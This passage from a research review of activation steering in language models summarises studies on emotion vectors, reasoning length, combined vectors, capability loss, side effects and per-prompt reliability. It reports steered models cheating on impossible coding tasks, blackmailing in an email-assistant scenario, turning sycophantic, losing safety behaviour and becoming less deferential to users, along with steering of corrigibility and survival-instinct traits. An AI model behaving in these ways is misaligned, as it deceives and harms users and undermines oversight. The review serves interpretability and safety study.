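| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, raising the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1 increased the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. Raising the strength of the "calm" vector over the same range reduced the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

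The blackmail figures come from an earlier version of the model because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, says that the released model rarely blackmails. The experiment therefore shows how much a small vector can change a tendency already present in a model, but it doesn't measure how often the released model blackmails.

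Measuring only the blackmail rate can also make a stronger setting look safer than it is. With the "angry" vector, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and then declined. At 0.1, the model announced the affair to the whole company, which the researchers didn't count as blackmail because doing so gave up the model's leverage. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result.

The change was not always visible in the model's writing either. When the researchers steered away from "calm", the model's reasoning filled with capital letters and interruptions. Steering towards "desperate" increased cheating about as much, but in the list example the reasoning stayed orderly.

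Steering towards the "happy", "loving" or "calm" emotion vectors made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. When a user said their paintings predicted the future, the unmodified model politely disagreed. At +0.1 on the "loving" vector it called the paintings "a profound gift", and at −0.1 it disagreed more bluntly. Neither setting combined honest disagreement with warmth, which Sofroniew and colleagues suggest developers should aim for.

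In an unmodified model, an emotion vector becomes active when that emotion matters to the next few words and then fades. Steering with a fixed coefficient instead adds the vector at every token, whatever the text is about.

### How long a model reasons

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, often at great length. Several research groups have looked for a direction that shortens this working. To find one, they need examples that differ in length or reasoning style but not in subject.

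*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) gets its vector by contrasting fast and slow answers, but uses only the first two steps of each fast answer and cuts the slow one to a similar length. The program adds the vector at every token, so a vector taken from the ends of short answers might make the model stop at once. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (2026) describes an approach that compares kinds of step instead. It treats steps in which the model reflects or changes course as wordy and steps that carry out a calculation as concise, then subtracts one group's average from the other's.

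The most careful test of the savings is in *VERS* (2026), which set its criteria for success in advance. It uses a direction that reduces expressions of doubt in the model's working. *VERS* found this direction in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and used fitted maps to transfer it to three larger models.

| | 1.7 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient | 1.00 | 0.75 |
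| Accuracy without steering | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | −2.1 | −0.1 |
| Paragraphs of doubt removed | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Tokens saved | 30.2% | 31.9% |

All three larger models saved 30% to 35% of their tokens. They already answered at least 97.8% of these 400 questions correctly, so the test could show little about whether the removed doubts had been useful. A model can do without most of its doubts on questions it nearly always gets right. But models of every size lost accuracy on a harder set of competition problems, where some doubts evidently help them catch mistakes.

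*The Halt Vector* (2026) reports that reasoning fell from 6,516 to 4,911 tokens, while accuracy fell from 81.2% to 79.2%. However, this result comes from an adapter trained to reproduce the effect of a steering vector, so it does not show control of an unchanged model. The test also used only 24 problems, selected because their reasoning could be compressed, and the researchers chose the settings using the same problems. A version with a lower target strength saved only 11% of the tokens.

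Failed answers can distort measurements of how much longer a steered model reasons. According to *Steering Under Compression* (2026), steering towards wordiness can make more answers fail, and the failures can be unusually long. Counting them would make the vector look more powerful than it is, so the study excludes them from its measure of length and reports their number separately.

### Several behaviours at once

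People often want more than one change, such as a formal tone with bullet points. Adding vectors in fixed proportions gives a single vector with one coefficient. Subbiah and colleagues tested how well this works.

They combined two vectors in four ways. One method removed any overlap between the vectors before adding them. Another applied each vector at its own layer. A third multiplied each vector by its tuned coefficient, then averaged the two. The last scaled both vectors to length 1, averaged them and multiplied the result by one shared coefficient. The table gives the average score for the two preferences and the coherence of the text, both out of 100.

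| Method | Qwen: preferences | Qwen: coherence | Llama: preferences | Llama: coherence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Overlap removed | 46.8 | 36.8 | 56.5 | 56.0 |
| Separate layers | 49.9 | 40.5 | 53.0 | 47.7 |
| Average of tuned vectors | 45.4 | 47.9 | 52.3 | 65.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | 36.5 | 97.0 | 46.2 | 94.5 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | 56.4 | 75.9 | 49.2 | 87.6 |

Every method scored 15.7 to 40.1 points lower than steering for one preference at a time. Only the equal-length methods kept coherence above 75, the minimum required when tuning the single vectors. One preference also often dominated the other. For example, with equal lengths at layer 20, Qwen scored 63.0 on the first preference and 49.7 on the second.

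Geometry explains much of this. Suppose the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Adding two in full gives a vector of length 1.41, and adding four gives one of length 2, so each behaviour keeps its full strength but the activation moves much further from normal. Averaging keeps the activation closer to normal but weakens every behaviour. The average of two vectors has length 0.71 and contains half of each, while the average of four has length 0.5 and contains a quarter of each.

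The same pattern appears when Subbiah and colleagues use up to four vectors on two practical tasks, writing summaries and writing emails, with preferences that make sense together. As they added vectors, the equal-length method produced more coherent text, but its text reflected the preferences less. With four vectors, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. A higher shared coefficient might recover some of the effect, but it would need retuning for each number of vectors.

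Even single vectors often worked less well on these practical tasks than on the short questions used to build and tune them. The drop was larger for summaries than for emails, perhaps because summaries are usually impersonal. Second-person narration and headings transferred badly in both models, though tweet style improved. The size of the drop is uncertain because a different judge scored the practical tasks on a different scale.

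### What a working direction doesn't prove

A vector that produces a behaviour when added is not necessarily how the model represents that behaviour. Suppose later layers set how polite the output is by adding the first two entries of an activation. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are at right angles, yet adding either one raises the total by 1. Adding (0, 1, 5) does the same, although its largest entry has no effect on politeness. A successful steering test shows that a vector affects something the model uses, but it can't show that no other vector would do the same or that everything in the vector matters.

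Real models behave like this too. Lu and colleagues found the Assistant Axis and the first principal component of the role vectors equally effective for their interventions, although the two directions could be as much as 45 degrees apart, since their cosine similarity was above 0.71 at the middle layers. They also think the assistant character probably isn't a straight line in activation space, and that some of it probably exists in the weights without appearing in the activations.

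Lu and colleagues note that earlier research also linked refusal to a single direction. But in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) found that they could set 85% to 96% of the entries of refusal vectors to zero and keep most of the effect. Vectors from different methods shared some of the important entries and acted through interchangeable parts of the model when added at the same layer. These parts mainly involved the information that attention heads pass on. Performance fell by only 8.83% when the researchers prevented steering from changing where the heads attended. The different vectors thus seem to work through the same mechanism, which explains why several of them can work without any one being the model's own representation of refusal.

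A vector may also act on a cause of a behaviour rather than on the behaviour itself. Claude blackmailed more often when steered towards "desperate", away from "calm" or "nervous", or moderately towards "angry". These vectors don't represent blackmail, but they change the conditions under which the model decides what to do. Claude, acting as an email assistant, still had to read the messages, notice the affair and work out how to use it.

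Removing a direction is a stricter test than adding one, because it shows whether the model needs something along that direction to produce the behaviour in normal use. If the behaviour survives, the model can produce it another way. Removal doesn't show whether the direction is enough by itself to produce the behaviour, so a claim that one direction represents a behaviour needs both tests, on inputs that differ from those used to find the direction.

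## How much capability does steering cost?

A steering vector that changes the intended behaviour can also make a model worse at maths or predicting text, or change it in other unintended ways. In small models, moderate steering usually lowers scores by a few percentage points on multiple-choice tests, and sometimes by much more on problems that need written working. The loss tends to grow with steering strength, so a figure for lost capability means little unless the amount of behavioural change is reported with it.

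### Steering within a budget

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested how far CAA can change a behaviour before the model loses more than a fixed amount of capability. The study used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5) and seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility, a survival instinct, a preference for immediate rewards, and willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Raj steered each behaviour up and down in each model, for a total of 56 cases.

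For each behaviour, Raj chose the layer where steering changed the behaviour most, without looking at capability. Raj then tried coefficients from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 at that layer and measured accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. MMLU covers academic subjects, ARC-Challenge covers school science, and HellaSwag involves choosing the ending that best continues a short text.

Raj put a 95% confidence interval around each change in accuracy. A coefficient met a budget of 3 percentage points only if the lower end of the interval was no worse than −3 on all three tests. For example, if the lower ends were −1.4, −2.6 and −0.9, the coefficient would meet a 3-point budget but not a 1-point one, because the worst is −2.6. From the coefficients that met the budget, Raj chose the one that changed the behaviour most, or 0 if no other coefficient helped. Raj then tested that setting, unchanged,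 on new questions.

| Budget | Cases with no steering | Cases with steering | Kept both behaviour and capability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 32 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 1 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 0 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

A setting kept the behaviour if it produced a clear change in the intended direction on new questions, and it kept capability if it met the same budget again. Across the 109 distinct settings chosen at any budget, steering changed the average probability of the intended answer by 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Most failures at the 1-point budget were due to capability, since 23 of the 24 settings kept the behaviour but only 9 met the budget again.

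Some of those failures may be due to chance, as Raj acknowledges. Suppose steering makes 2% of a model's answers wrong and corrects another 2%, so accuracy stays the same. With 1,500 questions, the interval would reach about 1 point below the measured change, so the setting would fail a 1-point budget about half the time. Choosing the strongest coefficient that passes also favours coefficients that passed by luck. A budget of 3 points leaves more room for this noise, yet 11 of the 55 settings still exceeded it on new questions.

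At 3 points, 12 of 14 settings kept both behaviour and capability in Qwen2.5, compared with 8 of 14 in Mistral.

### Losses on tests outside the budget

The budget limited losses only on the three tests used to set it. Raj also tested the settings chosen at the 3-point budget on predicting Wikipedia text and on solving the school maths problems in GSM8K, where the model writes out its working. Perplexity on the Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, with larger increases at higher relative strengths (rank correlation 0.819).

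Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, though the evidence supported a decrease in only 14 of the 56 conditions taken individually. Every condition used the same 64 questions, so each question accounted for 1.6 points and a modest loss could easily go undetected. The average is better evidence of a loss, but the exact size of the loss is uncertain because 64 questions are a small sample, even when reused across 56 conditions.

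Steering can do more harm when a model writes out its working, because the vector affects each step and later steps build on earlier mistakes. A multiple-choice test may need only one steered computation, and *Steering Under Compression* found that this can hide the harm completely. Adding a vector only at the last token of an MMLU question left accuracy flat at every coefficient, while adding it at every token reduced accuracy from 80% to 36%. Raj also starts steering where the answer begins, so the multiple-choice scores may understate the damage to longer answers.

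### Is the effect specific to the vector?

Any large disturbance might change a model's answers, so Raj compared each of the 109 settings with three kinds of control, with 20 directions of each. The first kind were random directions of the same length as the CAA vector. The second were computed from the same example pairs as the CAA vector, but with the positive and negative labels swapped at random. The third were random directions scaled until they changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts about as much as the CAA vector did.

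| Direction | Average change in behaviour (percentage points) | Settings where CAA exceeded the controls' 97.5th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAA | 12.4 | |
| Random, same length | 0.1 | 96.3% |
| Labels swapped at random | 0.1 | 72.5% |
| Random, same disruption | 0.3 | 84.4% |

The behavioural change therefore depends on the vector's direction and not just on how much the vector disturbs the model. CAA beat the swapped-label controls less consistently, probably because random swaps rarely cancel the true difference exactly. The resulting vector can still point partly towards or away from the behaviour, so its effects vary widely around an average of zero. None of the controls were tested for capability, so it is unclear whether a random direction would have reduced capability as much.

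### From multiple choice to free text

A setting that works on multiple-choice questions may not work when the model writes freely. Raj gave the four models 24 open questions for each of three behaviours, using the settings chosen at 3 points. GPT-5.6 Sol scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it showed the behaviour, with no indication of which answers were steered.

| Behaviour | Steered down | No steering | Steered up |
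| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Sycophancy was the only behaviour that steering could both increase and reduce. Steering could reduce refusal but not increase it, and hallucination rose slightly whichever way Raj steered. Llama 3.1 also had not finished its answer after 4,096 tokens on 7 of 24 questions when steered away from refusal, and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination. Raj excluded those questions for that model, so the averages leave out some of the worst failures.

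Results on new multiple-choice material were better. Raj built sycophancy vectors from opinions on either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject. The vectors shifted answers in the intended direction in 14 of 16 tests, and the shift was clear in 9. In the nine cases where a vector had clearly worked on its own subject, it typically kept a little under half of its effect on the other one. The hallucination vectors shifted answers as intended in 7 of 8 tests on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

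Nobody compared the judge model's scores with human ratings, so the open-ended results are less certain than the multiple-choice ones. The study also covers only CAA and only small models. Each layer was chosen before capability was considered, so a different layer might have given the same behavioural change with less loss of capability.

### Comparing costs at equal effect

Raj sets a budget for capability loss and looks for the largest behavioural change within it. To compare two models or methods, it is often more useful to fix the behavioural change and compare the losses. Using the same coefficient for both would be misleading because activation lengths vary widely between models. In *Steering Under Compression*, the average length at the steered layer was 9.4 in Llama-3.1-8B and 267.1 in Qwen2.5-7B.

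The study tested whether steering reduces capability more in quantised models, which store each weight with fewer bits. This saves memory but rounds the weights. At 16 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 gigabytes for its weights. At 4 bits it needs about 3.5 gigabytes, but each stored weight can take only 16 different values before rescaling. The researchers compared 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions of the same models and built a new steering vector for each version.

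They first chose a level of behavioural change from the 16-bit version, usually half the largest change it could reach. For every version, they then found the coefficient that produced this level and measured accuracy on GSM8K:

cost at equal effect = accuracy without steering − accuracy at the matched coefficient

Accuracy losses should be compared at coefficients that produce the same steering effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coefficient of 4 makes a 16-bit model 20 points more positive and lowers its accuracy by 4 points. The same coefficient lowers the 4-bit version's accuracy by only 3 points, but makes it only 10 points more positive. Making the 4-bit version 20 points more positive takes a coefficient of 7 and lowers its accuracy by 6 points, so it loses more accuracy than the 16-bit model for the same effect.

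The researchers steered the sentiment of three models. At the matched level, steering lowered the 16-bit versions' GSM8K scores by 2 to 5 points. The 8-bit versions lost 1.0 point less on average, with a 90% interval from 2.6 points less to 0.7 more. This interval lies within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance for treating the losses as equivalent. The 4-bit versions lost 1.7 points less, but the interval ran from 6.7 less to 3.3 more, so the comparison was inconclusive. Both results cover only three models and one behaviour, so neither completes the larger test the researchers had planned.

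The steering vectors barely changed at lower precision. Across the study's two behaviours, their cosine similarity with the 16-bit vectors was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits.

Even when steering has the same effect on two models, comparing how much accuracy each loses to it can hide losses from before steering. Sentiment steering reduced accuracy by 8 points less in the 4-bit version of Mistral than in the 16-bit version. But quantisation had already reduced Mistral's unsteered accuracy from about 54% to about 36%, so the 4-bit version had less accuracy to lose. Judging whether a compressed, steered model is good enough requires both its unsteered accuracy and the drop from steering.

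The method can also fail when an intervention stops a model from answering properly. The researchers could shorten the models' reasoning by only 12% to 30% before the models began returning empty answers. An empty answer has length zero, so the procedure could count it as the strongest possible effect and match the models at a point where they were failing. The measured loss of accuracy averaged 8 points where fewer than 5% of answers at nearby coefficients failed, and 53 points where at least 30% did. When the researchers excluded coefficients that made more than 10% of answers fail, making the 16-bit models reason for longer lowered accuracy by 0.6 to 2.3 points. These figures are less certain than those for sentiment, because some of the accuracy measurements were not taken near the matched coefficients.

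Comparing methods across a range of effect levels avoids having to choose one. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) did this for 23 methods, including some that use prompts or fine-tuning, on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. It averaged the losses on 11 measures, from fluency and maths to bias and truthfulness, and plotted the result against how clearly the answers expressed a chosen concept. Side effects generally increased with the intended effect. For the same effect, vectors learned by training usually caused smaller losses than vectors computed from averages, perhaps because training also penalises vectors that spoil the text.

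Weak steering with some vectors slightly raised the smaller Gemma's MMLU accuracy, but the gain disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vectors. The improvement therefore came from the vectors' particular directions, not from small disturbances in general.

### Reasoning, tools and larger models

Steering can change many answers without changing average accuracy, for example by correcting 8 answers in 100 and spoiling another 8. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) reports that steering corrected some faulty reasoning but made some correct answers wrong. Its method therefore steers only when a separate predictor indicates that the model will fail. Testing on harder problems may also reveal losses that don't appear on easy ones, as it did in *VERS*.

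When steering changes how often a model uses tools, such as a calculator or web search, the effect on performance depends on whether the task needs them. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reduced tool use in three kinds of task, and performance fell more on questions about time and users' intentions than on maths. Much of the loss on the time and intention questions came from successfully stopping the model from using its tools, because it couldn't answer them from memory. Steering in the opposite direction increased tool use but didn't improve overall performance, and in most settings made it worse.

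A vector can nevertheless change how often a model uses tools without disrupting its choice of tools. In *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026), raising the coefficient in five models took the rate of tool calls from near zero to near one, while the choice of tool stayed largely appropriate to the task. The two papers' results are compatible, because a model can choose the right tool and still make a call that isn't useful.

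Larger models can also lose a lot of accuracy. *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Auto Steer, Goodfire's tool for turning a description of a behaviour into a set of sparse-autoencoder features and steering strengths. The paper used it to steer two Llama models towards 14 behaviours, such as being funny, concise or empathetic, while the models reasoned through 171 MMLU questions.

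| | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy without steering | 64.1% | 85.5% |
| Accuracy with steering | 46.3% | 73.4% |
| Coherence without steering (out of 5) | 4.57 | 4.95 |
| Coherence with steering (out of 5) | 2.24 | 3.89 |

Steering reduced the larger model's accuracy by 12 points and the smaller model's by 18. Their behaviour scores rose by similar amounts, 0.48 and 0.56, so weaker steering of the larger model probably doesn't fully explain its smaller loss. The loss also varied greatly between behaviours. Steering the smaller model to be concise left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering it to be educational reduced accuracy to 24.7%, about what guessing among four answers would give. Sprejer and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required answer tag, so some of the loss reflects unreadable answers and not necessarily lost knowledge.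 They also tested only the steering strengths the tool selected, and lower ones might have reduced accuracy less.

Two vectors can reduce capability by very different amounts, even in the same large model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a method that largely preserved Llama-3.3-70B's capabilities when steering it towards compassion, but lowered its MMLU score by 16 points when steering towards honesty. The method acts only on tokens whose activations fall below a boundary. In this model, ordinary tokens fell below the honesty boundary, so the method steered them too strongly. Activation capping also acts only below a minimum, but it kept overall benchmark scores steady in a model of the same size. The results may differ because of where each method set its threshold.

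### Side effects on other behaviours

Capability tests would not detect that a model had become more talkative or less willing to admit uncertainty. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changes others, covering 67 behaviours in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. They tested each vector at five coefficients within the range that gave readable text. A judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on each behaviour, and the researchers fitted a straight line to see whether each score rose or fell as the coefficient increased.

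Steering one behaviour clearly changed another in 33% to 50% of the pairs tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. A typical side effect changed the score by 0.20 to 0.25 points across the range of steering strengths, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. Some vectors were much more selective than others. In the smallest model, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed 9.

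Some of the side effects in these counts are the same change measured in several ways. A single pattern, running from brief answers to elaborate ones, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. A model that explains more will also tend to score higher for thoroughness and for breaking a task into steps. But when Ong and colleagues removed this pattern, about half of the side effects remained largely unchanged, so steering does more than make answers longer or shorter.

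*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering for a harmless trait can also weaken a model's safety behaviour, even when the model's general knowledge scores barely change.

Steering an agent may have the side effect of changing which actions it chooses. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) steered a 35-billion-parameter agent for five traits, including persistence and careful handling of risk. Every vector mainly made the agent more autonomous and less deferential to the user. The persistence vector changed autonomy by 1.29 standard deviations but persistence by only 0.52. Autonomy and deference both depended on how often the agent consulted the user, so they count as one side effect. The tool-use vector also raised web searches from 22% of tool calls to 88%, a much less balanced mix than in the study of tool-call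 rates.

How closely two steering vectors align is a poor predictor of side effects. Cosine similarity is the same whichever vector comes first, but the side effects often depend on which behaviour is steered. In one of Ong and colleagues' models, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with clear effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Even the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. At a fixed relative strength of 0.2, Raj found that the cosine between two behaviours' vectors weakly predicted which way steering one would move the other (rank correlation 0.290) and barely predicted how far (0.042).

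Ong and colleagues made better predictions by accounting for later layers. They learned from unsteered text how a change at the steered layer affects those layers, then used linear probes to estimate which behaviours the change would strengthen or weaken. The method correctly predicted the direction of 68% to 78% of the side effects it flagged as important. An engineer could use these predictions to decide which behaviours to test first.

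## Does one setting work for every prompt?

One setting often doesn't work for every prompt. The same vector at the same coefficient can strengthen a behaviour on average but weaken it on many individual prompts, and it can have no effect on a different task. Researchers have developed methods that vary the strength by input, by token or by position in the answer. These usually work better than a fixed strength in published tests, but most of them no longer make the same change to every input.

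### How an average hides reversals

Suppose an engineer tries two vectors on 100 prompts and measures how much each vector changes the probability of the intended answer, in percentage points.

| Prompts | Vector A | Vector B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | +30 | +11 |
| 10 | 0 | +11 |
| 40 | −10 | +11 |
| Average | +11 | +11 |

Vectors A and B have the same average, but B moves behaviour in the intended direction on every prompt, while A moves it in the opposite direction on 40 prompts, which are called anti-steerable inputs. A higher coefficient wouldn't fix this and would probably push behaviour on those prompts further in the wrong direction. The difference between the two vectors doesn't show up in an average like the ones Raj reports. The table also doesn't show whether either vector would still work if someone reworded the prompts or changed the task.

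Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on individual inputs. They used CAA on two chat models now several generations old, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat, with 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality, opinions and AI risk. For each question, they took the output score of the answer that matched the behaviour and subtracted the score of the answer that didn't. They repeated this at seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope is the question's steerability, and a question with a negative slope is called anti-steerable.

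In several of the 40 datasets, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. The slopes formed one cluster around a positive value when steering worked well, as with corrigibility. They often formed two clusters when it worked poorly, as with a preference for immediate rewards, and one of the two could lie below zero.

### Biases in the answer format

Part of the problem came from the format of the questions. Tan and colleagues had randomised which answer matched the behaviour (A or B, "Yes" or "No") so that the vector wouldn't simply represent one of these answers. Even so, corrigibility was easier to steer when B was the matching answer, and self-awareness when A was. "Yes" was generally easier to steer towards than "No".

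Such a bias can remain even when the data is balanced. As an invented example, suppose the first number in an activation makes "Yes" more likely and the second tracks the behaviour. On questions where "Yes" matches the behaviour, the positive activation minus the negative one is (4, 1). On questions where "No" matches, it is (−2, 1). Averaging equal numbers of both gives the vector (1, 1), which still points partly towards "Yes".

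If each question responds to movement along its own difference, the vector's effect on a question is proportional to the dot product of the vector and that difference. This is 4 + 1 = 5 for the "Yes" questions and −2 + 1 = −1 for the "No" questions. The average effect is positive, but the vector moves half of the questions the wrong way. Balancing would have worked if the differences had been (3, 1) and (−3, 1), because the "Yes" parts would have cancelled.

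Correcting for the model's preference before steering wouldn't help either, because the bias is in how far steering shifts that preference. The answer format explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets and little in others. The share of anti-steerable inputs could be quite different in ordinary writing, which has no lettered answers.

### What predicts reliable steering

How well steering works seems to depend more on the behaviour and its examples than on the model. The 40 datasets ranked similarly by steerability in Llama and Qwen (rank correlation 0.769), even though the two models differ in size, design and training.

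Braun (2025) studied whether the activations used to build a steering vector explain why it works unreliably. The master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, is dated June 2025 and was released as a preprint in February 2026. Braun tested CAA on 36 datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat, and counted an input as anti-steerable if steering lowered the score of the answer matching the target behaviour relative to the other answer. Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets could be steered reliably.

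One measure is how well the individual differences agree with the vector made from them. In the invented example, the difference (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the vector (1, 1), while (−2, 1) has −0.32. The average is only 0.27, a sign that the vector fits some questions badly. This measure needs many examples, because each difference is part of the average it is compared with, which raises the similarity when there are few. Two differences of equal length at right angles to each other would each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with their average, but with 100 such differences it would be only 0.1.

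The other measurement is how well the vector separates the positive activations from the negative ones. Braun records each activation's position along the vector and computes

d′ = distance between the two group averages ÷ typical spread within a group

If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2 and the groups overlap only moderately. With a standard deviation of 4, d′ is 0.5 and they overlap heavily. Steering was more reliable on datasets with a higher d′. Bas and Novak found no such link, possibly because they measured the distance between averages without accounting for the spread.

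Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when one straight direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. If half the inputs needed a shift of (1, 0) and the other half (−1, 0), the average would be (0, 0) and no coefficient would help. A behaviour represented along a curve, or in several separate clusters, causes a milder version of this problem. But mislabelled or noisy examples could also lower both measurements, so a low value doesn't prove that the behaviour lacks a straight direction.

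If a behaviour is hard to control, rewriting the training prompts is unlikely to help. Braun compared seven types of prompt, which gave vectors pointing in noticeably different directions for the same behaviour. The vectors worked about equally well overall, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets.

### When the wording or the task changes

Tan and colleagues also built vectors from prompts without extra instructions, then tested them with instructions in the system prompt or the user's message that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Behaviours that were easy to steer without the instructions were usually easy to steer with them. The rank correlation between steerability in the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen, though the effects were weaker on average when the instructions were added.

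Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient, since people often want to steer a model towards something it doesn't normally do.

In July 2026, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues, in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tried to make models mention what had influenced their answers. They added a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or a tip from an insider, and checked whether the model's written reasoning included it. They tested Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B on questions from MMLU, the graduate-level science test GPQA and the reasoning test BBH.

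Steering reliably increased mentions of the cue only in Gemma-3 12B. With the professor cue, the increase was 26 percentage points on MMLU, 10 on BBH and 6 on GPQA. In Gemma-3 4B it was close to zero throughout, and in Qwen it was slightly positive only on GPQA.

Where steering worked, a vector built from one cue or dataset did about as well on another as a vector built from that other cue or dataset. The size of the effect depended mainly on where the researchers applied the vector. In Qwen, vectors from BBH and MMLU had no clear effect on those tests but made the model mention the cue more often on GPQA. A vector may still be useful on other tasks when it fails on the one it came from.

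How the vector was built also mattered little. Four methods gave increases of 24 to 28 points for Gemma-3 12B on MMLU. One used template text instead of the model's own answers, and another used a target sentence that named no cue.

These figures subtract losses from gains. If, out of 150 answers, steering adds a mention of the cue to 30 and removes it from 27, the net gain is 3 answers, or 2%. Reporting only the 30 would make a vector that merely disturbs the reasoning look successful. Nguyen and colleagues found several cases where large gains came with losses of similar size.

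On MMLU, steering raised the share of questions on which Gemma-3 12B chose the cued answer only slightly, from 32% to 35%. Among those answers, the share that didn't mention the cue fell from 31% to 5%. This suggests that greater reliance on the cue doesn't explain why the model mentioned it more often. Mentioning a cue still doesn't prove that the written reasoning describes how the model reached its answer.

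Steering may have failed on the smaller models partly because of the choice of layer. The researchers steered at the layer where a linear probe best detected mentions of the cue, but the probes were only modestly better than chance on GPQA. Probe accuracy was also unrelated to the steering effect across the four cues. That finding fits poorly with Braun's result on separation, though four cues are too few to be conclusive.

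### Reading the strength from the activation

If some inputs need a stronger push than others, and some need the opposite push, an obvious remedy is to make the strength depend on the input. Contextual linear activation steering (CLAS), the method proposed in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, keeps a fixed direction at each layer but computes the coefficient from the current activation h:

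coefficient = c · h + b

Here c is a learned list of weights, called a sensing vector, and b is a learned constant. If c = (0.2, 0, −0.1) and b = 0.1, the activation (3, 0, 4) gives a coefficient of 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, while (0, 3, 4) gives −0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3. The opposite signs push the two activations opposite ways along the same direction, so a rule like this could in principle correct anti-steerable inputs.

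The engineer first finds the directions, usually from 200 labelled prompts. Gradient descent then adjusts the sensing vectors, with the model frozen, so that the steered model gives a higher probability to ten example answers. This took 68 to 218 seconds per task, depending on the model. Searching for one good fixed coefficient took 2,130 to 10,604 seconds, because the model had to write full answers at every candidate strength.

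The table shows average success over 11 tasks, with 50 test prompts for each. The fitted directions come from the recursive feature machine.

| Model | Fixed strength | CLAS | Fixed strength, random direction | CLAS, random direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.3 | 58.9 | 22.9 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.1 | 86.5 | 32.0 | 72.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.8 | 83.6 | 24.7 | 63.1 |
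| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.4 | 88.0 | 35.6 | 65.6 |

The benefit varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 42% to 76% for step-by-step maths and from 43% to 65% for translation. It barely changed for positive sentiment (86% and 87.5%), and it fell from 82% to 77% for needlessly elaborate vocabulary. This fits Subbiah and colleagues' suggestion that a constant push works best for features of the whole text.

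Much of the control comes from the sensing vectors. In Qwen, a random direction unrelated to the task worked better with CLAS than a carefully chosen direction did at a fixed strength. Success with CLAS is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the behaviour.

CLAS also differs from the fixed method in more than adapting the strength to the context. It learns a separate rule for each layer from written answers, whereas the fixed method uses one coefficient for every layer. DSAS, another adaptive method in the same tests, varies the strength with the input but scales every layer by one shared number. With the same directions, DSAS stayed within 3 points of the fixed strength on every model, so adapting to context doesn't by itself explain the improvement from CLAS.

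CLAS can also steer different parts of one answer in different directions, while a fixed coefficient can only push the whole answer in one direction. In one demonstration, Llama-3.1-8B filled in a structured form with positive sentiment in one field and negative sentiment in another, while keeping the format intact.

### Imitating a prompt token by token

Instructions in a prompt affect some tokens much more than others. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) ran models on the same answer with and without an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and almost zero at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector changes the activations by the same amount at every token.

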